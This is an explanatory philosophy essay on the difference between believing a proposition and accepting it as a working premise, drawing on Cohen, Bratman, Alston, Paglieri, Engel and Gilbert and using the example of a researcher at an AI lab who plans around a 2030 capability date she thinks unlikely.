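# Accepting an organization's working assumptions versus believing them

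## What is the difference between believing a premise and working from it?

Since about 1980, philosophers have used "accepting" a proposition to mean using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not one believes it. Believing a proposition means taking it to be true. People usually act on what they believe, so they don't need to tell the two apart. The two differ when someone has a practical reason to plan from a premise that her evidence does not support. This happens often in organizations, where many people have to build one plan. Companies that develop advanced AI, for example, plan from premises about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, most of which nobody can yet check.

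Suppose a researcher named Judith thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will match human researchers by 2030. She joins a team at an AI lab that has based its roadmap on this happening. After reading the roadmap and thinking about it, she still puts the chance at 25%, but she plans her work as if it will happen. She picks projects that are useful only if AI reaches that level in time, and she turns down a six-year study because it would finish too late. In her memos she writes "since AI will match human researchers by 2030" and reasons from there. When visitors ask what the team is working on, she tells them the same thing, without adding that it is the team's assumption or that she doubts it.

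### Belief and credence

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, the philosopher William Alston lists the tendencies that come with this attitude. Someone who believes a proposition tends to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so when she considers it, and to believe whatever she takes to follow from it. She also tends to reason from it, to act in ways that would be appropriate if it were true, and to be surprised if she learns that it is false. Other states of mind can block any of these tendencies, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that she doesn't believe the proposition.

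Judith shows some of the signs of belief at work. She reasons from the 2030 premise, acts on it, and says yes when visitors ask about it, but she doesn't have the sense that it is true. If she sets the roadmap aside and asks herself whether AI will match human researchers by 2030, she answers "probably not", and she won't be surprised if 2030 passes without it.

Judith cannot fix this by deciding to believe the roadmap. Alston says that if he tried to make himself believe, right away, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know how to begin. A person can influence her beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing which arguments to read, but that is slow and may not work. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the usual explanation, which is that beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, and a practical advantage is not evidence.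 A bonus for believing the roadmap would give Judith a reason to want the belief but no way to form it. Belief also stays the same from one setting to the next. Soter notes that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun.

Judith's 25% is a credence, a measure of how probable a person thinks a proposition is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the standard way to interpret this number is through betting. Suppose a woman thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. She should then pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, which means her credence that it is open is 0.75. Judith thinks AI is three times as likely to fail as to succeed by 2030, so she should pay at most 25 cents for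 a bet that returns a dollar if it succeeds by then.

It is hard to find a level of credence above which a person counts as believing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fair lottery. A ticket-holder may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, on a lower credence, that her son is at school. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how belief and credence relate, and the encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes them as incompatible with one another. The dispute makes no difference for Judith, since nobody would set the threshold for belief as low as 0.25, but it does matter for a colleague who gives the 2030 premise 80%. Whether he believes it may have no clear answer, and his credence is more informative than a yes or a no.

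### Acceptance

The fullest accounts of acceptance come from L. Jonathan Cohen and from Michael Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). To accept a proposition is to adopt it as a premise. A person can do this by choice, for practical reasons, and in one setting without doing it in another. Soter's example is a lawyer who believes on the evidence that her client is guilty. She accepts that the client is innocent in the courtroom, because her profession requires it, but need not at brunch with friends.

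A person can also believe a premise without accepting it. Bratman describes someone who believes that a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because so much depends on its stability that she does not yet take it for granted. An engineer at an AI company might similarly believe that a new model is safe but refuse to plan on its safety until she has tested it.

Judith's reasons for accepting the 2030 premise are practical. If every member of a team planned around their own date, the projects would not fit together. Accepting the premise goes further than taking a 25% chance seriously. Suppose that ten months of preparation would save sixty months of later work if the premise turned out true, and nothing if it turned out false. At a credence of 0.25, the expected saving is 0.25 × 60 = 15 months, which is more than the ten months of preparation. Judith could approve that project on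 her own credence, without accepting the premise. The six-year study, by contrast, keeps its value if AI does not match human researchers by 2030, which she considers 75% likely. Someone who planned by her credences would probably hedge and keep a small version of it going. Judith drops it because the team has agreed to treat the date as settled, so her 25% has no part in the decision.

Soter, Cohen and Alston define acceptance differently. Soter uses the word only when a person works from something other than what she believes. Cohen also applied it to believers, and his wider usage suits a team in which some members believe the roadmap and others do not. Alston is stricter in another respect, since for him accepting a claim means regarding it as true. He imagines a defensive captain in American football who thinks a run up the middle is the most likely play, but isn't sure, and lines up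 his players for it. Alston says this captain may accept that the run is coming, or he may adopt it as a working hypothesis in order to position his players, without taking a stand on whether it is true.

By Alston's standard, Judith doesn't accept the premise but only uses it as a working hypothesis. This is partly a question of how to define "accept", and the looser sense is more useful for organizations, whose staff have to act on a plan whether or not they believe it. But Alston's distinction is real. A colleague who weighed the arguments and sided with 2030, without feeling sure, has taken a position he could defend as his own, whereas Judith thinks the premise is probably false.

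### Supposing, pretending and deferring

People also reason from premises they do not believe when they suppose something for the sake of argument, to find out what would follow. Soter points out that supposing changes a person's inferences but not her conduct, so she can suppose almost anything, including that a horde of angry elephants is standing outside her apartment. To accept that the elephants are there, she would have to stay indoors, warn the neighbours, and continue to act on that premise. Judith's team might spend an afternoon supposing that AI will match human researchers by next spring without changing any deadlines, but they have already changed several because of the 2030 premise.

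A suspicious observer would more likely accuse Judith of pretending. A pretender changes what other people can see but leaves her real planning as it was. If Judith recited the roadmap in meetings and quietly kept the six-year study running, she would be pretending. Bratman denies that acceptance is mere pretence, and Soter's reason is that a person who accepts a premise also uses it to guide her private thinking, including plans and inferences that nobody else sees. Alston similarly defends churchgoers who accept Christian doctrine without feeling certain of it. They pray and worship like other believers and try to live by the doctrine, and he thinks it wrong to call this make-believe.

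His defence depends on the claim that these people accept the doctrine as true, so Judith cannot use all of it. Hers has to rest on what she does at her desk. That defence is good for her desk work, since she did turn the study down, but weaker for her conversations with visitors, because she is only telling them something rather than planning anything with them.

Deference is different again because it changes belief itself. A person who defers, in this sense, moves her view towards that of someone she thinks is better informed. *Six Roles for Inclination* begins with a person who judges that something is so, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that they are probably right. Her belief has changed, though her first view still seems right to her and she has found no flaw in her reasoning. Judith's 25% may include some deference. Perhaps the published arguments alone would have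 taken her to 10%, and she added the rest because her new colleagues have seen unreleased systems and she has not. That would be an ordinary response to evidence, since a well-informed person's opinion is evidence.

In everyday speech, "I defer to the team on this" can mean either "I now think the team is right" or "I will do it the team's way". Here, only the first counts as deference, and the second is acceptance. They differ in what would undo them. If Judith learned that the roadmap's 2030 date had been chosen without evidence, she should give up whatever part of her credence came from deference, but she might keep planning by the roadmap until the team changed it. If the team moved the date to 2035 to fit a budget cycle, she would plan from 2035, but her credence should not change.

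### Risk premises at a frontier lab

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Like any organization, they have working assumptions, which are claims they base their plans on whether or not their members believe them. Some of these assumptions concern customers or the price of computer chips. Others can be called risk premises, and they are of three kinds: claims about how AI will develop, how dangerous it is, and what reduces the danger.

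Judith's premise is about when AI of a given power will arrive. Premises of this kind shape hiring and the choice of research, because work that finishes after that AI arrives is of little use. They also include a date, so although people may argue about what counts as matching a human researcher, Judith and her team will have a fair idea by the end of 2030 who was right.

Another kind of premise is about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, so that it reliably does what its developers intend and does not cause great harm. A lab that plans as if the problem is manageable will expect to solve it by testing and improving models as it goes. If it plans as if the problem is very hard, it has reason to slow down, or to put most of its effort into safety research before it builds anything stronger. Evidence is relevant to this premise too, but it is harder to interpret, because good behaviour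 in today's models may not carry over to more powerful ones.

The remaining kind of premise concerns the lab's own effect on the world. The premise is that a cautious developer at the frontier reduces danger, because it can find safer methods, set an example or influence regulation, and because less careful companies would otherwise take its place. The opposing view is that one more strong competitor speeds everybody up. Settling the question would require comparing the actual world with one in which the lab had never existed, which nobody can observe. This premise is also more personal for the staff than the others, since it may be why some of them took the job.

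The three kinds of premise are logically separate. A person can expect powerful AI soon and think it easy to make safe, or expect it late and think the lab does harm in the meantime. But a strategy may need one premise of each kind to be true. Someone who thinks three premises are each 70% likely to be true, and independent, would put the chance that all three are true at about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). She might believe each premise and still think that the plan probably relies on a false one.

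### Three questions about Judith

The example states Judith's credence, but real employees seldom disclose theirs, and their work is a poor guide to it. Soter observes that a person who believes a proposition and a person who accepts it with complete success could reason and act in exactly the same way. An outsider who read only Judith's memos would think she believed the premise. What she says outside work would be a better guide, for example what she tells a nephew who is deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate.

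Suppose that in two years Judith's estimate of the chance that AI will match human researchers by 2030 has risen to 60%. She may have changed her mind for the ordinary reason, that new AI systems impressed her. Or she may have written "since AI will match human researchers by 2030" so many times, among people who write it too, that she no longer notices that it is an assumption. Both may have happened, and Judith may be unable to say how much of the rise each explains.

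Whether she is being honest may depend on what her listeners know. Her teammates know that the 2030 date is the roadmap's starting assumption, and can read her memos with that in mind. The visitors, who don't know this, hear a researcher at a frontier lab tell them when AI will match human researchers, and they may well go home thinking she believes it.

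## How do Cohen and Bratman define acceptance, and is it really distinct from belief?

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in a 1989 article, "Belief and Acceptance", and then in a book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He thought philosophers had let the concept of belief dominate the theory of knowledge, and he asked which of the two attitudes several practices call for. For example, he asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors cannot help believing or what they have decided to accept. Bratman reached a similar distinction by studying how people plan. The two definitions overlap but differ, and later philosophers have doubted that acceptance is a separate attitude.

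### Cohen's definitions

Cohen defines belief as a disposition normally to feel, when one attends to the subject, that a proposition is true and its negation false. Alston, who quotes the definition, notes that it includes "normally", because a person can have the disposition without the feeling. She may have trouble remembering, be concentrating on something else, or have too many relevant beliefs for all of them to come to mind at once. Belief in this sense is involuntary, since people don't choose how things strike them. It also comes in degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty.

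For Cohen, to accept a proposition is to "have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, which means including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. Acceptance is voluntary, because people can choose their policies, and all-or-nothing, because a person either has a policy or lacks it. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, points out that Cohen did allow for degrees at the stage before acceptance, since one proposition can be more worthy of acceptance than another. A finance director may find the case for one sales forecast only slightly better than the case for its rival, but once she has put that forecast in the budget, the budget contains only that number and doesn't show how unsure she was.

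Cohen also thinks that if a person accepts some premises and sees that a conclusion follows from them, she accepts the conclusion too, whereas belief does not work this way. Suppose Judith, who plans from the 2030 date, also accepts that a certain safety test takes three years to develop. Once she sees that the team must therefore start by 2027, she has to plan on that as well. She may not feel any urgency about it, because a person can follow a proof to the end without feeling that the conclusion is true.

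Philosophers who like the broad distinction have objected to Cohen's account of belief. Engel says he does not see exactly what "feeling that p is true" means. Alston rewords it, because someone can have beliefs without having the concept of truth, and he refuses to reduce belief to a feeling. He thinks believing a proposition also involves tendencies to reason and act from it, whereas Cohen treats reasoning from a premise as part of acceptance alone. On Cohen's view, a man who believes it is raining and reasons from this that he needs an umbrella must also accept that it is raining. Alston sees no point in adding acceptance here, since a firm believer already has everything it would give him. He finds a use for it only where the belief is weak and a decision can support it.

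### Bratman's adjustable background

Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited resources for thinking and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. They therefore settle parts of their plans in advance, and each settled part raises problems for later thinking and narrows the solutions. Someone who has decided to spend Friday in Boston has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that conflicts with her other plans or with what she believes about the trains. Bratman argues that attitudes other than belief also guide such reasoning, contrary to the usual theory that beliefs supply all the facts on which it relies.

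Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, explains that a person's beliefs form her default background, which she takes for granted unless she has a reason not to. In a particular context, she can adjust this background by adding something she doubts or leaving out something she believes. She accepts, in that context, whatever the adjusted background contains.

Bratman contrasts acceptance with belief in four respects. Three are familiar from Judith's case. Acceptance can vary with context, respond to practical considerations and be a matter of choice, whereas belief normally cannot. The fourth is what he calls an ideal of agglomeration, that a person's beliefs should fit together into one view. Someone who believes that Anna is in Paris and also believes that Ben is in Paris should be ready to believe that both are. What a person accepts in one context need not fit with what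 they accept in another.

In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri lists Bratman's five kinds of reason for adjusting the background. The mildest is that doing so simplifies reasoning. Lennertz gives the example of a physicist who uses Newton's laws to work out where a projectile will land, although she knows that the total evidence, including the evidence for relativity, is inconsistent with them. The error is too small to affect the answer. Paglieri notes that Bratman did not think such cases could prove that acceptance differs from belief. One could just as well say that the physicist believes Newton's laws are accurate enough for her purpose.

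Another reason is that some errors are more serious than others. Bratman imagines a builder deciding whether to do a construction project all at once or in two parts. Each subcontractor can give only a range of costs. Being cautious, the builder takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range, then checks whether he has enough money. If the carpenter estimates $20,000 to $30,000 and the plumber $10,000 to $16,000, he plans around a total of $46,000. But if he were betting on the actual total, he would reason differently and might guess $38,000.

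Cooperation can also require a shared premise. Lennertz describes a person who has lost her keys and thinks there is a 1–5% chance that they are in her office. Her partner will help her look only if she agrees to proceed as if the chance were 25%. If she needs the help, it is reasonable for her to agree and to search accordingly, even though her estimate has not changed.

Special relations to other people provide a fourth kind of reason. In Bratman's example, someone's close friend is accused of a terrible crime. The evidence against the friend is strong, but he insists he is innocent. When planning a dinner party, that person might, out of loyalty, take the friend's innocence for granted and invite him as usual. If the same person were on the jury, loyalty would be a bad reason for assuming innocence.

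The last kind of reason is that planning cannot begin without some assumptions. A soldier in a war zone writes a letter one morning saying he doubts he will survive the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to carry it out, and Bratman asks how else he could plan.

### Where the accounts differ

Belief plays a larger role in Bratman's theory than in Cohen's. For Cohen, a belief is a tendency to feel that a proposition is true, and the proposition becomes a premise only when the person accepts it. In Bratman's theory, beliefs serve as premises by default, and a person needs a special reason only to depart from them. Both would say that Judith accepts the 2030 premise, but Bratman's theory makes it easier to see what is unusual about her. She has added a premise to her background that she would have left out if she had gone by her evidence alone.

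Cohen and Bratman also seem to disagree about how long acceptance lasts. Lennertz observes that Cohen distinguished acceptance from using a premise just once, although he elsewhere allowed that a person may accept something for immediate purposes only. Bratman ties acceptance to a context, however brief. A visitor who adopts the 2030 date for one afternoon's planning meeting would clearly accept it in Bratman's sense, but less clearly in Cohen's. The difference matters little for a roadmap that a team uses for years.

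Whether acceptance has degrees matters more. Cohen says it does not, and Bratman leaves the question open in his 1992 paper. Lennertz argues that a person can accept a probability, which means treating something as likely to a certain degree for the purposes of an inquiry. He imagines a hiker whose weather models make her between 51.073% and 54.924% confident of rain. She works from 50% because it is easier and will not change her decision about the umbrella. Judith's team could likewise adopt "a 50% chance by 2030" as its premise. Everyone would still plan from the same number, but the plan could include some projects that would be useful only if AI arrives later. The team dropped the six-year study because it had accepted the date outright.

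As his example of the football captain showed, Alston reserves acceptance for claims that a person regards as true. His clearest case is a philosopher who studies the arguments about free will and concludes that they favour the libertarian position, which holds that people have free will and that this is incompatible with determinism. She finds the opposing arguments too strong to feel sure, but she still announces the position as hers, defends it against objections and draws consequences from it. A person who merely assumes something for a limited purpose takes on none of these commitments, and may even be assuming it to help her decide whether to accept it.

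Acceptance has limits in both Alston's strict sense and the looser one. Alston says his philosopher could not accept that human beings are unconscious automata, given her view of the arguments. Lennertz says he could imagine that gravity does not apply to him, but could not accept it, because he could not reason and act on that basis. A team leader can therefore ask people to plan from a premise they doubt, but there are some premises they could not plan from.

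### How improbable can a premise be?

When one error is worse than another, it can be sensible to plan on something that is probably false. Suppose that preparing for an event means a loss of 1 unit whether or not the event happens, and being unprepared when it happens means a loss of 10. If *p* is a person's credence that it will happen, her expected loss is 1 if she prepares and 10 × *p* if she doesn't, so preparing has the lower expected loss whenever her credence is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. Judith's credence is 25%, so her expected loss if she doesn't prepare is 2.5. She should therefore prepare for AI that matches human researchers by 2030, although she thinks it probably won't arrive by then.

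However, a roadmap contains many decisions, each with its own threshold. Suppose a second preparation costs 4 and would also prevent a loss of 10. Its threshold is 40%, so on her own credence Judith would make the first preparation and skip the second, for a total expected cost of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. If she accepts the premise, she treats the early arrival of AI as settled and makes both preparations, which costs 1 + 4 = 5. Acceptance is worthwhile only if its other benefits, such as less time spent deliberating or better coordination with her colleagues, make up for the extra 1.5.

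Plans usually rely on several premises at once. Suppose a lab's strategy relies on five, and a manager has a credence of 80% in each. If the premises are independent, her credence that all five are true should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. She should expect one of the five to be false, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. To be 80% confident that all five are true, she would need to be about 96% confident in each.

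This result depends heavily on the assumption that the premises are independent. If the same facts make them all true or all false, the joint probability could be as high as 80%. If they exclude one another, it could in principle fall to zero. Some premises about AI do conflict to a degree. For example, the sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time there will be to learn how to make it safe, so if a strategy relies on both early arrival and thorough testing, its premises may be less likely to hold together than the multiplication suggests.

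The 33% would be awkward for someone who believed all five premises outright. Under Bratman's ideal of agglomeration, she should be ready to believe them all together, but her credences imply that at least one is probably false. She is in less trouble if she only accepts them. By Cohen's principle about deduction, she then accepts that all five are true, but this commits her to using them together, not to thinking it probable that all five are true. She also has a practical reason to use them together, since five premises that may each be true or false can combine in 32 ways, and few organizations could write a plan for every combination. If a premise turns out to be false, it may waste only the work that depended on it rather than ruin the plan.

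### Could beliefs and goals do the same work?

Judith's credence and the costs were enough to justify her first preparation, without any mention of acceptance. Paglieri thinks the same is true of Bratman's examples. The builder believes that the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and that they would put him in deep financial trouble. He wants to avoid that trouble and still finish the project in a reasonable time. These beliefs and goals fully explain why he budgets as he does. Paglieri finds it unnatural to add that the builder "accepts" that costs will soar, when it is clearer to say that he does not want to take the risk. Similarly, someone who guards her bag from every passer-by in a rough neighbourhood need not accept that each of them is a thief. She believes that theft is possible and prefers to take precautions.

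Paglieri treats the other examples the same way. The person whose friend is accused may have the same beliefs about the friend's guilt at home and in court, but he wants to be loyal when he plans the dinner and to reach the truth when he sits on the jury. The soldier is convinced that giving in to despair would prevent him from doing his duty, and he wants to avoid that disgrace. If he had no sense of duty and a tendency to brood, Paglieri says, he could reasonably lie low in a trench. On this view, "acceptance" is at best shorthand for certain combinations of beliefs and goals, and nobody has said precisely which ones it covers.

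Paglieri is persuasive that the builder's caution is an ordinary response to risk. The soldier's case is also weaker than it looks. His plan for his own afternoon only has to cover the outcomes in which he is alive to carry it out, so he can make it without assuming that he will survive. Accepting that he will survive would make a difference to decisions that also matter if he dies. For example, if he had the unit's only map and planned by his credences, he would give someone else a copy before setting out, but if he took his survival for granted, he would see no need to.

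The two explanations differ, then, in whether a person hedges. Suppose the friend is accused of robbery. A host who thinks he is probably guilty but wants to be loyal might invite him and lock away the silver, while a host who takes his innocence for granted leaves it on the table. Judith is like the second host, since she has kept no part of the six-year study going.

Paglieri could answer that Judith also has the goal of keeping to the team's plan, which probably explains why she dropped the study. But to explain her conduct, we would still have to specify which premise she treats as settled, and in which part of her life. "Acceptance" is a convenient name for treating a premise this way, even if beliefs and goals caused her to do so. There may also be a psychological reason to treat acceptance as more than a name, since Soter argues that it involves a distinct process that keeps a belief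 from having its usual effects.

Paglieri includes acceptance in his own theory. He proposes that accepting a proposition is a conditional disposition, a readiness to believe it or act on it when certain circumstances hold. The host is disposed to treat his friend as innocent if he is planning a social event, and he keeps this disposition while he sits on the jury, where the condition is not met. Judith is likewise disposed to plan from 2030 if she is doing the team's work, so she does not have to change her mind every evening when she goes home. Paglieri regards such dispositions as basic, not compounds of simpler attitudes, and he challenges his readers to find a case of acceptance that has no conditions and is not just belief.

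The theory is less convincing about belief, which Paglieri defines, in contrast to acceptance, as a readiness to act on a proposition no matter what. In Bratman's ladder example, the man believes the ladder is stable but still checks it before he climbs. By Paglieri's definition he would not believe it, and people would have very few beliefs about anything dangerous. One can reject this definition and keep the conditional account of acceptance, which does not depend on it.

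### Is acceptance independent of belief?

Engel agrees that acceptance is voluntary and depends on context, but he denies that it is independent of belief. In many of the standard examples, he says, people would not accept the premise unless they already believed it to some degree. In one of these, from Immanuel Kant, a physician has to treat a patient in danger from an unknown disease. He judges from the symptoms that it is phthisis (tuberculosis) and treats it as such, though he knows that another doctor might diagnose it more accurately. Another of Engel's examples is a man who thinks it will probably rain, takes it for granted that it will, and carries an umbrella. If he did the same on a sunny day when every forecast predicted dry weather, his behaviour would be odd and to some extent irrational. Engel compares him to Schopenhauer, who reportedly always insisted on sitting near the door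 in case of fire.

The lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts that he is innocent seems to be a counterexample. Engel replies that even she accepts his innocence because of her belief, since she would not need to make a special effort to treat him as innocent if she did not think him guilty. Engel likens her to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the sirens.

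This reply proves less than Engel wants. It shows that a belief can help cause acceptance, but the belief here is that the client is guilty, while the lawyer accepts that he is innocent. She also doesn't need that belief, since a colleague with no opinion about the client's guilt would have the same professional reason to argue from his innocence.

Engel's umbrella example does show that acceptance has to depend on credence in some way, and the earlier calculation suggests how. If being unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing, a premise less than 10% likely doesn't justify the precaution. The man in Hong Kong looks irrational because his credence is too low to justify even carrying an umbrella. But 10% is far below anything that would count as belief, so a person can be confident enough in a premise to plan from it without believing it. Engel's claim that the builder's planning assumption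 depends on his subjective probabilities can therefore be true even if the assumption is not a belief.

Engel also makes a more troubling comparison, with self-deception. On Cohen's account, a self-deceiver believes one thing and accepts the opposite, as the lawyer does. Engel thinks this is right for at least some cases, and that the self-deceiver is irrational because what a person accepts ought to be connected to what she believes. The lawyer's acceptance is connected to her belief, since she knows what she believes and could say why she argues otherwise in court. The same is true of Judith, who can state both her 25% estimate and her reason for planning from the 2030 date. A colleague who had the same doubts but could no longer bring himself to think about them would be closer to the self-deceiver, even if his work were identical to hers.

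Robert Stalnaker, by contrast, treats belief as one kind of acceptance. In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, which Paglieri quotes, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true in some way and "to ignore, for the moment at least, the possibility that it is false". Presuming, assuming and supposing are other ways of doing this. So anyone who believes something also accepts it. Paglieri objects that people sometimes refuse to act on what they believe, as the man on the ladder does. But Stalnaker's definition is loose enough to allow for this example, since the man may still treat the ladder as stable in other ways, such as by telling a neighbour that it is.

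Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. A follower of Stalnaker would say that Judith accepts the 2030 premise as an assumption, not as something she believes. He would still need to explain how these two kinds of acceptance differ, and he could use most of Bratman's contrasts to do so.

In *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, Clarke challenges one of these contrasts. He argues that belief also depends on context, because whether someone counts as believing a proposition depends on which alternatives she is considering. If he is right, the same state of mind might count as belief in the premise when Judith is in a roadmap meeting where nobody considers a later date, but not when she is at home. Variation between contexts would then not prove that an attitude is mere acceptance. The other contrasts would remain. Judith took up the premise by choice and for practical reasons, and her credence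 is 25% in both places.

### The planner's reply

Paglieri and Engel may be right that credences and goals could, in principle, produce everything that Bratman's planners do. A defender of Bratman can reply that real people can't do the calculations. Engel reports a similar point from critics of the view that rational action needs only degrees of belief, who say that anyone who tried to assign precise degrees to her beliefs and calculate from them would face a combinatorial explosion. Five premises have 32 combinations, which might be manageable, but twenty have 1,048,576. Members of a team also start from different credences, so they would have to reconcile their numbers before each decision and again whenever one of them changed her mind. If they agree to treat certain premises as settled, they can divide up the work and rely on one another's results.

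Many people also lack precise credences from which to calculate. Lennertz discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga that shows how this can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow is vague, somewhere between 10% and 80%. She is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. The second wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. But if she uses the high end of her range for the first bet, its expected value is 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −$5, and she declines. If she then uses the low end for the second, its expected value is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −$7.50, and she declines again. With any precise credence she would have had reason to take at least one bet, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%.

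An organization can make the same mistake over a longer period. Suppose a team's credence that AI will match human researchers by 2030 is equally vague. In January, it uses the low end of its range and decides not to prepare for early AI. In March, it uses the high end and cancels a long study because the results would come too late. Each decision was reasonable given a probability within the range, but the team now has neither the preparations nor the study. Lennertz, developing an idea of Sarah Moss's, argues that a person in this position should accept a particular probability and reason from it. She can change it later, but switching back and forth with each decision defeats the purpose of accepting one.

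This case is the hardest for the view that acceptance is only shorthand. The team's beliefs are consistent with any figure from 10% to 80%, and its goals may not favour one over another. To explain what the team does next, we have to know which figure it settled on, which is a further fact beyond its beliefs and goals. Paglieri might call this fact an intention, or part of a plan, and deny that it is an attitude to the truth of anything. Even so, a person can hold a premise fixed in her planning without changing her view of its probability, and this is the point that matters for Judith.

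The planner's reply justifies setting the probabilities aside between decisions, but not permanently. With the costs used earlier, accepting the 2030 premise cost Judith 1.5 units more than following her credence of 25%. If her credence fell to 5%, she would do best to skip both preparations, at an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while acceptance would still cost her 5, so the difference would grow to 4. If her credence rose above 40%, the difference would be zero, because she would make both preparations anyway. Judith can notice such a change only if she still knows what her credence is, and she will not find it in a roadmap that states the date as a fact.

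## What does an organization's assumption ask of the people who work there?

When people at Judith's lab say "we think AI will match human researchers by 2030", they may mean that most of them personally think so, or that the lab has settled on the date and everyone should work from it, whatever they privately think. Judith, who puts the chance at 25%, could agree with the sentence on one reading and doubt it on the other. Philosophers who study groups disagree about what it means for a group to hold a view, and their answers have different implications for what she owes her colleagues.

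### When does a group hold a view?

The simplest view, which philosophers call the summative view, is that a group believes something if all or most of its members do. Anthony Quinton defended it in 1975. Gilbert and Pilchman note in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that Cohen said something similar, but added that when people say a group believes something, they sometimes mean that most of its official representatives do.

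If the summative view is right, joining the lab gives Judith no new duties and only adds one person to the count. The lab's view would also be oddly unstable. If 51 of 100 employees believed in the 2030 date and two of them changed their minds, the lab would stop believing in it, even though nobody had revised the roadmap.

Margaret Gilbert, the summative view's best-known critic, has a more direct counterexample, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. A company happens to appoint the same people to two committees, one to write a dress code and one to assess its new phones. Every member thinks spandex trousers are wrong for the office, and they all know that the others agree. It seems right to say that the dress code committee believes this but not that the phone committee does, yet counting the members' beliefs gives the same result for both.

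Gilbert also argues that a group can hold a view that none of its members believes. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, tells Karen that it's a lovely day, and she agrees for the same reason. When they meet Fred and he grumbles about the weather, Karen can properly tell him "We think it's a lovely day", even if neither she nor Joe privately thinks so.

A group can adopt a view that most of its members reject, even when everyone votes sincerely. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, describe three judges who must decide whether to admit a student to a doctoral programme. The rule is to admit students who are good at both mathematics and English writing. One judge thinks the student is good at both, another thinks only the mathematics is good, and another only the English. Mathematics and English each get two yes votes out of three, so under the rule the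 judges should admit the student, even though only one of them thinks the student qualifies. Similarly, if a lab's managers voted separately on each premise of a strategy, they could adopt every premise even though most managers thought at least one was false.

Gilbert's alternative, which she called the "joint acceptance" model in *Modelling collective belief*, is based on commitment. In her later wording, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. Roughly, each must speak and act so that together they resemble a single person who believes it. They make the commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready to make it, and a murmur of agreement in a meeting can be enough. Because they made it together, none of them can cancel it alone. Judith can change her mind about her own decision to go to the shop, but she needs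 the others' agreement to be released from the team's commitment to 2030.

Most employees do not help write a roadmap. Gilbert allows for this by saying that people can commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader declares, in the right setting, to be the group's view. They may then be committed to a view without knowing what it is. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela doubted that her account could cover large companies. It is hard to see how a worker on IBM's assembly line has expressed any readiness to uphold IBM's view of this year's profits.

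Tuomela's own account relies on people's positions. An organization's rules give some members, perhaps the directors in a company, the authority to settle its views. Tuomela calls these members "operative". The organization holds a view when its operative members, acting in their positions, use that authority to jointly accept it as the organization's view. The other members then tend to go along with it, or at least ought to, and people in the organization understand this. Herzig and Lorini repeat Tuomela's example of the Communist Party of Ruritania, an imaginary country. At the end of the 1980s, the party accepted that capitalist countries would soon perish, but none of its members really believed it.

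The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that Tuomela's account is circular, because it explains a group's view by saying that certain people accept something "as the view of the group". This is a problem for a theory of what group belief is, but it matters less at Judith's lab, where the managers who approve the roadmap know they are choosing the date everyone will use for planning.

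### Belief or only acceptance?

Gilbert calls the result of a joint commitment a belief. Her critics, whom she named "rejectionists", say it is only acceptance. One of them, K. Brad Wray, argues that groups adopt their views voluntarily and in light of their goals, and that the members need not believe them, all of which are marks of acceptance. Cohen had already concluded that organizations accept premises rather than believe them, because he takes belief to depend on feeling, and organizations have no feelings.

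Gilbert replied in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, and she and Pilchman later developed the argument with an example. Six strangers are sitting in a train compartment. One says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective view, and forming it has made them a group, though the view is all that unites them. According to the rejectionists, acceptance is willed by the party that accepts. But this group did not exist before the view did, so it could not have willed the view, and the view is not a case of acceptance.

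Another rejectionist, Raul Hakli, thinks that a group can nevertheless form a view at will, which nobody can do with a belief. Gilbert had imagined a couple, Fran and Trudy, who agree that they need to believe together that their future is bright. To have that collective belief, one of them must still say "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other must concur. Hakli answers that this step requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that the couple might lose interest or have second thoughts before taking it, but they don't claim to settle the matter. They conclude that the question is misplaced, because philosophers developed the concepts of belief and acceptance by studying individuals and should not expect either to fit groups exactly.

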